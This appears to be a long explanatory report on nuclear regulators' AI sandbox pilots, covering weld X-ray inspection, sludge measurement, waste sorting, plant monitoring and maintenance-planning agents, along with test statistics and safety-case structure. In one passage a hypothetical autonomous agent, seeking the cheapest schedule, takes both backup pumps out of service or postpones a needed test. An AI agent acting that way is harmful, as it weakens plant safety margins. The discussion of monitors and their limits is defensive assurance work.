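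Where failure would have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advised users to assume that the AI will fail, setting its probability of failure to 1. This deliberately pessimistic assumption is meant to be used until better methods exist, and it forces the designer to provide enough protection elsewhere. The designer still has to consider how the AI might fail, because an arm that stops needs different protection from one that pushes against the wall. The regulators therefore recommended a separate hazard analysis for each way of deploying the system.

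In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that position has changed little. There has been more progress on the design of the system around the component. By April 2026, ONR saw indications that suitable architecture might make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

### Locked algorithms and old data

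The participants recommended that sites lock an AI algorithm and control any later modification. A system that kept learning in service might be acceptable as an aid with no safety role, but they doubted that a licensee could justify one for anything that affected safety.

Adelard's account of retraining helps explain this. When programmers correct conventional software, they can usually show that the change has not caused faults elsewhere. Retraining a model may remove some errors and create others, including on inputs that seem unrelated to the new data. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and a continuously learning system keeps changing after the test. To justify such a system, a licensee would have to show that every change it could make to itself would be safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

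The group also thought that self-learning systems might challenge current guidance on two nuclear site licence conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists as Licence Condition 22, "Modification or experiment on existing plant", and Licence Condition 24, "Operating instructions". ONR and the Environment Agency did not explain the conflict, but it is easy to see. Under Condition 22, a licensee needs arrangements to classify and control any modification that may affect safety, from the first proposal to commissioning, and ONR can order it to halt the work. When a system retrains itself, it changes without anyone having proposed or classified the modification. Under Condition 24, the licensee must provide the operating instructions needed for safety, which are hard to write for equipment whose behaviour keeps changing.

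The regulators named two corresponding conditions in environmental permits, 4.3.5 and 1.1.1a. ONR later reported that a review commissioned by the Environment Agency in 2024 found no significant problems with permit conditions. However, that review covered digital and robotic innovation in general, so it does not settle whether a self-learning system could comply. Mulvana and colleagues also found some incompatibility with licence conditions, but for a different reason. Existing guidance on nuclear safety cases deals with sites and facilities, and their safety case was for a single small system.

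A locked model can become less accurate as the plant changes. Developers can make it more resilient by training it on a wider range of data, but it may then be less accurate on the most common inputs. Otherwise, they must update it from time to time and repeat the relevant tests.

Moving an AI system to a new site or task raises the same problem, so the pilot's participants presumed that old training data would be inadequate. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC gave the example of using a weld-inspection model on another type of metal weld in a different operating environment. For the glovebox, the participants noted that factory tests might not be enough and that the licensee might have to test the system where it would be used.

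### What sets the level of caution

The pilot identified three main factors that determine how cautious a licensee should be. Authority is the AI's power to decide or act, from advising a person to acting without checks. Significance is the harm a failure could cause to safety, security or the environment. Continuous learning is how much the system changes itself in use. The regulators' fuller list also includes the application's complexity.

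These factors must be considered together. An AI system that only gives advice can be dangerous if it misleads people about a critical component, and a fully autonomous robot may be tolerable in an enclosure where it can do no harm. Significance can also be difficult to judge. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC described an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, causing the reactor to shut down too and placing extra demands on its safety systems.

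The two pilot applications suggest that risk also depends on how easily people can notice a failure. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) includes this factor in a proposed risk scale. For an AI system with a minor effect on safety functions, Adelard rates the risk as low if failures are detectable and medium if they are not. For a system with a significant effect, the ratings are medium and high. A plausible but wrong report that a component is sound would get the higher rating because it is harder to notice than a robot hitting a wall.

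The recommended response to this uncertainty was to deploy AI in phases. Inspection software would first advise and later supervise, building experience on systems with no safety, security or environmental significance. For the glovebox, participants outlined how the AI would learn from an operator, then work under an operator's supervision, and finally act autonomously within limits set by conventional equipment.

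Evidence from one phase may only partly apply to the next. If an inspection system reads the same plant data after the advisory phase as it did during it, the advisory results may still show how accurate it is. They are much weaker evidence of how people will behave once they no longer inspect every location themselves. A licensee moving to the next phase would have to identify which evidence still applied and replace the rest.

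### Do two cases favour principles over rules?

The regulators' preference for flexible principles rested on the difference between the two sets of deep-dive topics.

| Structural inspection | Robotic glovebox |
|---|---|
| Phased deployment, from adviser to supervisor | Whether to put a reliability figure on the AI component |
| How people and AI interpret varied data | Design of the whole system, including protection around the AI |
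| Keeping the safety case sound as developers retrain the system | Modifications, maintenance and future behaviour |
| Skills of designers, operators and the organisation | How people and AI share work, hand over control and reach a safe state |

The inference has some merit, because a rule that every AI system must have an automatic safe state would make sense for a robot arm but mean little for software that reads inspection reports. A rule about the strength of containment would also be useless for inspection.

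But the topics overlap more than the regulators' description implies. Both groups examined how to manage a system that changes over time and looked at the people who work with it. Most participants chose topics for both applications at the same sprint, so they may have preferred to spread the eight topics over different subjects.

Even if the two cases differed greatly, a regulator could still write prescriptive rules, with one set for robots and another for inspection software. The cases count only against a single detailed rulebook for all nuclear AI. Several of the pilot's firmest findings would work quite well as rules for both applications: locking the algorithm, assuming failure where the consequences are significant, and presuming that training data are inadequate after a transfer.

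The regulators acknowledged that two applications gave a narrow view, and wrote only that the difference "may suggest" a preference for principles. When they released the report, ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* left the question open, listing "evaluating whether" such an approach was preferable as one of the recommendations.

Adelard observed in 2026 that many organisations had published principles for AI but had given little attention to how engineers should apply them to a real system. It recommended breaking each principle down into claims and identifying the evidence that would support them. An applicant can use a principle such as "maintain human oversight" only after establishing who must check which outputs, how quickly, and what would show that the checks work.

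## Later rounds: weld X-rays, waste, plant monitoring and maintenance agents

For the second British project, Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, supplied the case on weld inspection. Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, supplied the case on measuring radioactive sludge and sorting solid radioactive waste. All the systems use supervised machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples that people have labelled, and all the models are frozen after training.

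The international RegLab exercises went further. They considered software that monitors a whole power station and AI agents that plan its maintenance.

### Reading weld X-rays

A weld may contain pores, elongated cavities called wormholes, or places where the metal has not fused. Any of these could let radioactive material leak, so a radiographer currently looks for them in X-ray images. The companies propose that two AI components read the images first. One would pick out the images that show a defect, and the other would sort the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable".

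ONR describes the radiographer's new role in two slightly different ways. In the problem statement, the radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect and periodically checks the images that the AI has cleared. In the summary of the application, the radiographer only checks a sample of the AI's decisions. A false alarm adds a few minutes of reading if a person confirms every actionable defect, but it could lead to an unnecessary repair if nobody does. Under either description, nobody has to read every image in which the AI finds a defect and classes it as acceptable.

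The target is the industry standard of 90% detection at 95% confidence, so the AI would only have to match current practice. Two components in sequence make the target harder to reach, because either one can miss a serious defect. If each component handled 95% of actionable defects correctly, and their errors were independent, the pair would catch only about 90%.

Training data are scarce because good manufacturing produces few defects. ONR advises developers to decide early whether they can use images from other applications or synthetic ones. Welds in other applications may look different, and synthetic images will contain only the kinds of defect that somebody thought to create.

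The companies have trained and tested their models on images of each type of defect, with no "normal" images in either set. This makes sense for learning what defects look like, but most images in service will show sound welds. The sound metal around each defect gives the developers some idea of the false alarm rate, but to measure it properly they would need to test the system on complete images of sound welds.

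Picca told Hall that AI could reduce workers' radiation dose during tests and shorten inspections, which might speed up construction. ONR quotes a "high level estimation" of about £20 million in benefits for a typical new-build project, but does not say who made it.

### False alarms and missed defects

Developers can usually adjust a detection system's sensitivity. A more sensitive system misses fewer defects but flags more sound welds. The group concluded that a dutyholder should consider this balance, known as the operating point, when writing the system's requirements. The following invented figures show the choice for 10,000 images, of which 100 contain an actionable defect.

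| | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable defects found | 90 | 98 |
| Actionable defects missed | 10 | 2 |
| Other images wrongly flagged | 200 | 1,500 |
| Images for a radiographer to review | 290 | 1,598 |

The more sensitive setting finds eight more defects but requires the radiographer to review about 1,300 more images. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on what a missed defect could do. A licensee might accept the less sensitive setting for a pipe with a second barrier around it but not for one without.

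Checking a sample of the cleared images would not make up for a poor choice of setting. With the less sensitive system, the AI clears 9,710 images, ten of which contain a defect. If a radiographer rereads one in 20 at random, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Sampling can show that the system has become much worse, but it is an unreliable way to find individual defects. ONR therefore expects the licensee to deal with missed defects by other means as well.

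### Measuring sludge

Staff who put waste sludge into storage skips need to know how runny it is before they decide how far to fill each skip. The proposed system would film drops of sludge and trace each drop's outline as it changes shape. Established algorithms would then use these changes to estimate the sludge's shear strength, the stress it can bear before it starts to flow. The operator would receive a numerical measure of runniness, and qualified staff would make the final decision.

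The AI therefore does only part of the work, and an engineer can check that part fairly easily by comparing the traced outline with the video frame. Shear strength would be harder to check, because nobody can judge it reliably by looking at a number on a screen.

The preliminary target is for the AI to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. This is much less demanding than the weld target, and is tolerable only because a person makes the decision and can compare several readings. The operator would still need a way to recognise which reading was wrong.

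The developers have not yet created the training data. They will probably drop materials with known properties in a test rig and film the results. This would give accurate labels, which are hard to obtain for radioactive sludge. But real sludge may be less uniform than the test materials, and the lighting and camera position may differ too, so good results on the rig would not show that the system works on site.

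ONR cites a potential saving of £100 million to £500 million, a figure it takes from Sellafield Ltd's annual research review (2025). The wide range suggests that the company is quite unsure how much the technology would save.

### Sorting solid waste

The sorting system would use AI and a camera to identify specific items in mixed waste, replacing a visual check by an operator. A separate gamma detector, which does not use AI, would then measure the radioactivity of each identified item. The aim is to separate intermediate-level waste from low-level or non-radioactive waste more quickly.

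This application has the largest gap between current performance and the goal. The AI detects about 80% of the items it should. ONR reports that the existing manual process, which combines careful inspection with gamma checks, achieves zero "misconsignment" (sending waste to the wrong category). The companies want to keep that record while sorting faster.

The gamma check protects against only one kind of mistake. If the AI picks out the wrong item, the detector should show that its radioactivity does not match. If the AI overlooks an item, that item never reaches the detector. The consequences then depend on which items the AI is looking for, and ONR does not specify this. Suppose there are 100 such items and the AI finds 80:

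- If it is removing intermediate-level items from low-level waste, the other 20 stay in a waste stream that is not meant for them. This is misconsignment.
- If it is removing low-level items from intermediate-level waste, the other 20 go into more expensive storage than they need. This wastes money but is much less of a safety concern.

A licensee proposing the first arrangement would need a further check on the waste left behind, such as a gamma measurement of the whole container. An 80% detection rate might be good enough straight away for the second arrangement.

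ONR suggests using early operation to learn how often such a system makes each kind of mistake. The operator would begin with strict controls and relax those that proved unnecessary. Designers have to plan for this from the start, because staff must be able to adapt the building and equipment later. The approach also delays some of the savings, because the operator would initially pay for both the new system and the extra checks.

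The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear sites, told a research seminar in March 2026 that the sorting technology could save more than £400 million in storage and disposal costs if developers perfect it and sites apply it to a wide range of mixed waste. ONR repeats this estimate and the one for sludge without a breakdown, so readers cannot tell whether they allow for the cost of building and maintaining a safety case.

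### When something changes

Even when a model is frozen, a licensee has to decide which changes around it require new tests. ONR distinguishes intentional changes, such as an upgrade or planned maintenance, from unintentional ones, such as a gradual shift in the data. The licensee would assess whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or any safety function that relies on the output. It would then repeat only the tests whose results the change had put in doubt.

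Replacing a broken camera in the sorting system might require a few test images if the new camera is identical, or a full set if it is different. Changes that nobody decides to make are the hardest to manage. For example, workers might start clearing another part of a building and send the sorter items that it has rarely processed. No engineer would have filled in a change form, so the licensee would also need routine monitoring to detect the change in the waste.

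The group did not set thresholds for any of this, so a company that wants to use AI now would have to propose its own and persuade the regulator to accept them. ONR also expects that, in the near term, each application will need its own evidence framework, proportionate to the AI's role and the risk it could add.

### Suppliers and liability

The companies are developing the weld and sludge systems themselves, so they can examine the training data and decide when to change the model. A company that buys AI from a supplier may not be able to do either. ONR expects it to be an "intelligent customer", which means understanding the product well enough to judge whether it is suitable and how it could fail. These skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector.

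Intellectual property could be a serious obstacle. A licensee needs details of the data and test results for its safety case, but a supplier may regard them as trade secrets. Similarly, if the supplier updates the model without explaining the change, the licensee cannot work out which of its earlier tests still apply. ONR advises companies to consider these matters early in their dealings with suppliers, which is sensible because a buyer has less bargaining power once it has built its plant around the product.

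A dutyholder can contract out some governance work to a supplier, but it remains legally accountable. If a purchased system cleared a defective weld, the licensee would still be responsible for the safety of the site and could not excuse the failure to the regulator by citing the supplier's assurances. It might recover money from the supplier, depending on the contract.

Security is part of the same problem, because an attacker could tamper with training data, a model or the other software it depends on. ONR therefore wants licensees to establish where each came from and to keep checking throughout the system's life.

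### Losing the skill to check

Regulators and companies agreed that a safety case should consider how reliance on AI might affect people's skills, awareness and safety culture. They thought this was especially important where a person is supposed to make the final decision on the AI's recommendation, and where people have to take over when the AI is unavailable.

Radiographers now learn to inspect welds by reading many X-rays, most of which show nothing unusual. If an AI read the X-rays first, trainees would see far fewer, and most of those would come with the AI's answer attached. Ten years later, the site might have few people who could tell when the AI was wrong.

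The AI system would need those people, because ONR expects specialists to help define the training data, validate the system, monitor it in service and overrule it where necessary. A licensee could have radiographers read some images without seeing the AI's result. This would maintain their skills and provide an independent check, but it would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

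Training also has to address how much people trust the system. Users who trust it too much accept its mistakes, while those who trust it too little repeat all its work. ONR recommends showing users how uncertain an output is and explaining when they should intervene. It also recognises that staying attentive is difficult and tiring, and clearer information on a screen does not fully solve this.

### "No fundamental reasons" is not approval

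ONR concluded that there were "no fundamental reasons" why the systems would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is useful to a company deciding whether to spend more on development, because it means nobody found a legal or technical principle that would obviously rule the idea out. It does not show that any of the systems is safe.

The participants could not have made such a finding. The sludge system had no training data, the sorting system missed about a fifth of its targets, and the weld models had not been tested on a realistic mix of good and bad images. No licensee had yet shown that any of the systems met its requirements on site. ONR says compliance will depend on the detailed design, the setting and the assurance built into each system.

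ONR also writes in its report that the participants raised no fundamental concerns that could prevent further development and "initial trials". This is closer to encouragement, but a trial at a licensed site would still need its own justification. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

The British work was more concrete than in the first pilot. ONR considers the main difference to be that companies provided more detail, which allowed participants to discuss numerical targets. Such targets are consistent with the glovebox group's refusal to give an AI component a probability of failure, because meeting a target in tests does not establish a failure rate in service.

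The basic approach to safety had changed much less. Each model was still fixed and did a single task, and most had people or conventional equipment to catch at least some of their mistakes. ONR noted that in some of the cases machine learning did not play a significant role in the overall operation. It deliberately left out generative AI and systems that keep learning. This made the discussion manageable, and ONR pointed out that a person can check a defect marked on a radiograph more easily than the output of a general-purpose system. However, the findings give little help to a licensee that wants to use one of the excluded systems.

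### Monitoring a whole plant

At the first RegLab workshop, in Toronto, participants considered AI that monitors live data from many sensors in a nuclear power station and looks for unusual behaviour. For example, a pump bearing might normally run at 60°C when the pump is at half load. A reading of 70°C at that load might be well below the alarm setting but still suggest that the bearing is starting to wear. A system that has learned how temperature varies with load could warn the operators early.

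The NEA lists four aims for the proposed system: detecting faults early, managing risk as it changes, scheduling maintenance according to risk, and justifying operation "closer to the limits and conditions of operation". The last aim makes the AI much more important to safety. Suppose a component must not exceed 300°C, and operators keep it at 280°C to allow for faults and inaccurate readings. If they trust the AI to detect problems sooner, they might run it at 290°C to generate more power. If an AI system only adds warnings, the plant keeps its existing protection when the AI fails. Here, the operators have given up half their margin because of the AI, and a fault it misses could use up the remaining 10°C.

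Participants accepted that AI could improve safety margins and reduce costs. But they insisted, according to Nuclear News, that a plant operating closer to its limits have diverse and redundant barriers so that it would not depend on the AI alone.

### Why an explanation is not enough

An explainable AI system gives some account of how it reached its output, such as which sensor readings influenced it most. The RegLab participants considered this essential for a safety case. NEA reports that they wanted systems to "show their working" in a form that engineers could measure and audit. The participants also concluded that explainability alone was not enough for uses with high safety implications.

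An explanation can be accurate while the answer is wrong. Suppose the AI reports that a pump is healthy because its vibration readings have been steady for a month. That may be how the model reached its conclusion, but the readings may be steady because the sensor is stuck. A good explanation for today's answer also doesn't show how often the system will be right next year. And if the AI misses a fault, there may be no alert to examine.

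Participants therefore preferred to use AI alongside another method that could reveal its errors. In a hybrid model, engineers compare the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics-based model of the plant. Alternatively, they keep conventional analysis as the main method and use AI as a second opinion.

Hybrid models work best where conventional methods can already give a reasonable answer, but AI would be most valuable where it can detect patterns that those methods miss. If the AI warns of a fault and the physics model shows nothing wrong, the operators do not know which to believe. When they use the AI for early warning, they lose little by investigating. But if they want to run the plant harder because the AI finds no fault of a certain kind, a physics model that cannot detect that kind of fault provides no real confirmation.

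### Good data and clear boundaries

Power stations already collect a great deal of operating data, which makes them a natural place to use AI, but the RegLab group stressed that the available data may not be suitable. A safety case needs data that represent the conditions in which the system will work, with records of where they came from and what people have done to them. Participants suggested independent verification, traceability, audits and tight limits to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on.

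Such boundaries are awkward for a system meant to detect unusual conditions. A plant that has run well for decades will have plenty of data on normal operation and little on serious faults. When something new happens, the system may correctly detect that the readings are unfamiliar, but it has no good basis for identifying what is wrong or how urgent it is. One reasonable response would be to let the system raise alerts outside its boundaries and leave the diagnosis to people.

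Records also differ between plants. One operator may record a failed valve as a standard code, and another as a sentence typed by a technician. The report on the exercise recommended common classifications and descriptions of data, standards for testing AI, and clearer limits on its use. The NEA is preparing a separate project that could help with some of this. OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* (2026) describes plans to work on data, compare algorithms and provide practical training, and states that some of RegLab's findings strongly support the programme. Shared data and benchmarks would let regulators compare systems on the same test, which they cannot do in a discussion workshop.

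The group also noted that live data on a plant's condition could help regulators as well as operators, but might change the legal responsibilities of both. If an inspector could see the same warning as the control room, people might ask after an accident why the regulator had not acted. Under the British project's principle, the dutyholder would remain accountable, but this does not settle what a regulator should do with information it receives in real time.

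Workers also feared that AI would replace them, and participants, like the British group, worried about opaque systems and declining human skills. One suggestion was to set expectations for AI decisions by starting from what the industry already knows about human decisions in nuclear operations.

### Agents that plan maintenance

About 40 participants from eight countries attended the second RegLab workshop on the Korean island of Jeju in May 2026. They examined AI agents, systems that carry out a task over several steps with some independence. According to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026), these agents would optimise equipment reliability and maintenance planning. The group considered one scenario in which people supervised the agents and another in which the agents were fully autonomous.

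The hypothetical agents would work within AP-913 and AP-928, two standard processes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. AP-913 covers equipment reliability, and AP-928 covers work management. Participants in the 2024 international pilot had already discussed autonomous maintenance planning.

The potential savings are a strong reason to return to the subject. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), an American government laboratory, estimated the savings from using AI to automate 131 steps in the management of maintenance and other work at a nuclear plant. Planning was the most expensive of the six phases, at $7.79 million per reactor unit each year, and the laboratory estimated that AI could save 99.1% of that. Carrying out the work cost $4.45 million, of which AI could save an estimated 40.1%. Across all six phases, the estimated savings add up to about $14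 million out of $18.4 million. These estimates do not show whether an agent would produce safe plans.

An agent that only plans maintenance can still affect a plant's safety. Suppose a power station has two backup pumps in case one fails. An agent looking for the cheapest schedule might take both out of service at the same time. Each job would be reasonable on its own, but together they would leave the station without a backup pump. An agent could also postpone a test on a pump that seems to work. If the pump had a fault, nobody would find it until they needed the pump.

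A human supervisor might notice the clash between the two pumps if they had time to study the whole schedule and did not simply approve it. In the autonomous scenario, something else would have to prevent it. Conventional software could reject any plan that breaks a fixed rule, such as "never remove both backup pumps together". That would work for dangers engineers can state in advance, but it would be less effective against a series of small, individually permissible delays that gradually made the equipment less reliable.

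Plans are also harder to test than weld readings. Specialists can usually agree on whether a weld image shows a defect that needs action, but a month of maintenance can have many acceptable schedules, and the effects of a poor one may take years to appear. Adelard says a general obstacle to assuring AI systems is the lack of a clear specification of what they should do, and planning is a good example. Before acting on an agent's proposals, a licensee could compare them for a period with those of experienced planners, but disagreement would not always mean that the agent was wrong.

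The OECD NEA promised a public report on the Jeju exercise, but it does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the participants considered full autonomy feasible or what evidence they would want for it.

The NEA announced that the third RegLab would hold online workshops on remote operations later in 2026, and it does not appear to have released any results. Remote operations was not on the list of future topics that Sefta and Smeatham presented in September 2025. If the project keeps to four rounds, only one remains for the two listed topics not yet covered, cyber security and safety cases.

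## How sandbox findings feed a safety case

ONR expects to handle specific applications of AI through its ordinary dealings with licensees. A sandbox finding therefore changes nothing on a site until a licensee uses it in a real safety case. Discussion can help the licensee work out what it has to prove, but most of the proof has to come from analysis, tests and, where possible, trials.

### What discussion can contribute

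Some findings make a requirement more precise, such as the weld group's advice on balancing missed defects against false alarms. Others identify a hazard, such as the risk of a chain reaction in the glovebox, or show that a claim has no support. For example, the lack of normal welds in the test images left the developers without good evidence about false alarms.

None of this shows that the system works. Specialists may agree that a model should recognise a certain defect, but the model may have learned something else. Adelard gives the example of a medical system meant to find anomalies in X-rays that instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive images. A weld model could similarly learn to recognise the lettering on one workshop's films. Participants could not discover this through discussion, but they could ask for a test on films from several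 workshops.

Discussion comes closest to being evidence when the claim is about the requirements themselves. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, identifies expert review and simulation as the two most common ways to validate machine learning requirements. A sandbox workshop is a form of expert review, but its participants review a mock case, so the licensee would have to repeat the exercise with its real requirements.

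A supervised trial can add performance data, but only for the conditions it covers. If a site tries an AI weld-inspection system for six months on stainless-steel pipes with one X-ray machine, the results apply to that material, that machine and the defects that happened to occur. The strict controls that ONR recommends for early operation protect the plant, but they can also hide evidence of the AI's performance. If a radiographer corrects the AI's mistakes and nobody records them, the licensee learns very little from the trial.

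### How many defects make a test?

The weld target is a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that a system that detects 90% or fewer of these defects should have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test.

The simplest test is to show the system *n* images, each with one actionable defect, and require it to find them all. A system with a true detection rate of 90% passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 images, which is slightly too high, and 4.7% for 29. The smallest test that meets the standard is therefore 29 hits in 29 independent trials.

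To allow one miss, the licensee must add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. For 46 images, the sum is 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 4.8%, so 45 hits in 46 also meets the standard. Allowing two misses requires 59 hits in 61.

Good systems often fail a small test. A system that detects 95% of defects has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, and even one that detects 99% fails one time in four. Developers will want to adjust a failed system and try again, but repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass. If a company tests five versions that each detect exactly 90% of defects, there is about a 21% chance that at least one will pass, even if each test uses fresh images. The licensee could instead decide in advance to allow five attempts and require a system to find 44 out of 44 defects, which brings the overall chance of a false pass back below 5%.

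The calculation also depends on the images being independent and representative. Ten X-rays of the same weld do not count as ten trials. Detecting twenty-nine obvious wormholes is little evidence of how well the system finds a faint lack of fusion, so a cautious licensee would test each type of defect separately. Because a system could detect every defect by flagging every image, the licensee would also need to set a limit on false alarms.

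A live trial is slow when few welds have defects. If one image in 100 contains an actionable defect, the site has to process about 2,900 images to collect 29. The licensee also has to establish which images contain defects. Suppose 100 welds have a defect, and the radiographer and the AI both find the same 90 and miss the same ten faint ones. The AI's detection rate, measured against the radiographer's findings, will appear to be 100%. To find the other ten, the licensee needs a different method, such as ultrasonic inspection or cutting open a sample of welds.

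### Claims about rare failures

A 90% detection rate is a modest claim by the standards of nuclear protection. For rarer failures, the same reasoning gives the "3/*n*" rule. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the licensee cannot rule out at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

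To support a failure probability of one in 100, the licensee therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. To support one in 10,000, it needs 30,000, which would take 300 days at 100 trials a day. A single failure during those trials raises the number needed to about 47,000.

Engineers can often do without such numbers for conventional software by testing it at the edges of its permitted inputs and using their knowledge of the code to predict what happens in between. Adelard explains that this does not work for most AI models, which can fail far from any obvious boundary. These models also have so many possible inputs that developers can test only a tiny fraction. A statistical claim about an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on whether the test images are a fair sample of the inputs it will receive in service.

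In Britain, the justification for a computer-based safety system normally has two parts. The licensee shows that the developers worked to a high standard throughout, and an independent team then examines whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. Adelard finds that AI creates problems for both parts, because developers have no settled good practice to follow and the independent team can do little with a complex model except test it from the outside. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software.

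### When three readings are better than one

The preliminary target for the sludge system is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. Let *p* be the probability of getting one drop right. If the three results are independent, the probability of getting all three right is *p*³, and the probability of getting exactly two right is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The probability of getting at least two right is the sum of these, 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

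A system that gets 90% of drops right will have at least two correct results in 97.2% of sets. One that gets two-thirds of drops right will succeed in only 74% of sets, so the target is stricter than it sounds. ONR does not specify what proportion of sets must succeed. If it required 95%, the system would need to get about 86.5% of individual drops right.

Taking three readings helps much less if the errors have a common cause, such as a dirty lens. Suppose the system still reads 90% of drops correctly overall, but half its errors come from problems that spoil all three readings at once, affecting 5% of sets. In the other 95%, it must read about 94.7% of drops correctly to keep the same average. The chance of success is then 0.95 × (3 × 0.947² − 2 × 0.947³), or about 94.2%, so the failure rate roughly doubles from 2.8% to 5.8%. If every error affects the whole set, the failure rate is 10%,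 the same as with a single reading.

Shared errors are also harder to notice, because three wrong readings may agree and an operator who sees the same figure three times will probably trust it. A trial therefore has to include changes in lighting, camera position and sludge, and the developers should analyse the results by set as well as by drop.

The same problem affects sites that use several copies of an AI system as backups for one another. Developers can vary the copies slightly by reordering the training data or using different parts of it. Adelard warns that the effects are unpredictable, so each version would need its own tests. The copies would also still share more important causes of failure, such as wrong labels or an incomplete requirement.

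### What happens if the AI always fails

The first pilot's advice was to set the AI's probability of failure to 1 where a failure would have significant consequences. An invented example shows how this affects a safety case. Suppose that once every ten years, on average, welders leave a defect that would cause a leak. A radiographer misses one such defect in ten, and a second barrier fails to hold one leak in 100. If these failures are independent, the expected frequency of a release is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

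| Arrangement | Chance that inspection misses the defect | Chance that the barrier fails | Expected release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer reads every image | 0.1 | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| AI replaces the radiographer, and the licensee relies on its 90% test result | 0.1 | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| AI replaces the radiographer, and the licensee assumes it fails | 1 | 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |
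| As above, with a better barrier | 1 | 0.001 | Once in 10,000 years |
| AI assists a radiographer who still reads every image, and the licensee assumes the AI fails | 0.1 | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |

The assumption makes little difference if AI is added to existing protection. If AI replaces a person whose work counts in the safety case, the calculated risk rises tenfold, and the barrier has to become ten times more reliable to compensate. A radiographer who rereads one in 20 of the images the AI has cleared would reduce the chance of missing a defect only from 1 to about 0.96.

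Shifting the burden of proof from an AI model to a conventional barrier can still be sensible, because engineers can examine the barrier in ways they can't examine most AI models. Showing by tests alone that the barrier fails no more than once in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, but engineers can also calculate its strength and inspect its parts.

A failure probability of 1 may not be the worst case, because "failure" in the table means only that the AI finds nothing. The AI might also flag sound welds and cause unnecessary repairs, some of which could introduce new defects. If these repairs doubled the number of dangerous defects, they would also double every frequency in the table. Separately, if the radiographer became less attentive after seeing the AI's answer, the two would no longer be independent.

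### Building the case around the whole system

The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators agreed on joint principles for AI in 2024. The principles cover existing engineering standards, human and organisational factors, the design of the surrounding system, lifecycle management, and documentation of the safety case. According to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, the regulators thought it unlikely that nuclear standards written for AI would be available soon. They advised using existing nuclear standards in the meantime, while considering how AI differs from other technology.

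These principles tell a licensee which subjects to cover, but not what evidence would be enough. Adelard comes closer to that by setting out three claims a licensee could make about the effect of an AI failure:

- The rest of the system can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- A failure could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people will prevent it.
- A failure could cause a hazard, but the AI reduces other risks by more, and the remaining risk is ALARP.

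A licensee may need different claims for different hazards. The strong glovebox wall supports a claim that the robot's failure can be tolerated, but only for collisions. If the robot also reduces the operator's radiation dose, that benefit could help justify a risk that the wall does not control.

For the second claim, the licensee needs a way to detect when the AI may be unreliable. Adelard divides automatic monitors into those that check the AI's surroundings and inputs, its internal state, or its outputs.

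An input monitor for weld inspection might reject films that are too dark. Darkness is simple to measure, but a rule that recognises every unfamiliar kind of image is much harder to write. Software that tries to detect unfamiliar inputs usually learns from the same training data as the AI, so it has some of the same weaknesses. Controlling the surroundings may be easier, for example by installing better lighting around a camera. Monitoring the model's internal state generally means using its own measure of confidence, which may be high when the answer is wrong.

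Output monitors can be much more dependable, but they limit what the AI can do. Suppose staff can safely fill a skip to 70% with any sludge, and the site wants AI to identify stiffer sludge so that they can fill some skips to 90%. A conventional device that stops filling at 70% would make the AI's mistakes harmless, but it would remove the reason for using AI. A device that stops filling at 90% would allow the fuller skips, but it would no longer protect against sludge that the AI wrongly judged to be stiff.

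Adelard recommends that the system's normal operating envelope lie inside two larger regions: the conditions in which the whole system is safe, and those in which the AI is known to be effective. A sandbox can help identify the safe region because engineers already understand much of the plant. They find the effective region mainly by testing, and the AI model may have isolated faults even inside it.

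A monitor also needs a recovery plan. Conventional equipment often cannot take over the AI's task, so the monitor will probably hand it to a person. Adelard lists how much monitors can reduce risk as a question for further research, so a licensee that wants to rely on one has to produce its own evidence that the monitor detects failures in time and that the person can then deal with them.

### Evidence for the AI itself

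Even with protection around the AI, the licensee still has to test it to show that using it is worthwhile. AMLAS provides a method for this part of the case, and ONR arranged a session on it for participants in the second project. AMLAS was a suitable choice because it focuses on supervised models that finish learning before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that learn from rewards.

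AMLAS has six stages. Engineers begin by deciding which of the whole system's safety requirements the AI component has to meet. A component with a reliable backup can have a less demanding requirement. The engineers also state the assumption that the requirements for the whole system are correct, which the licensee has to justify elsewhere in its safety case.

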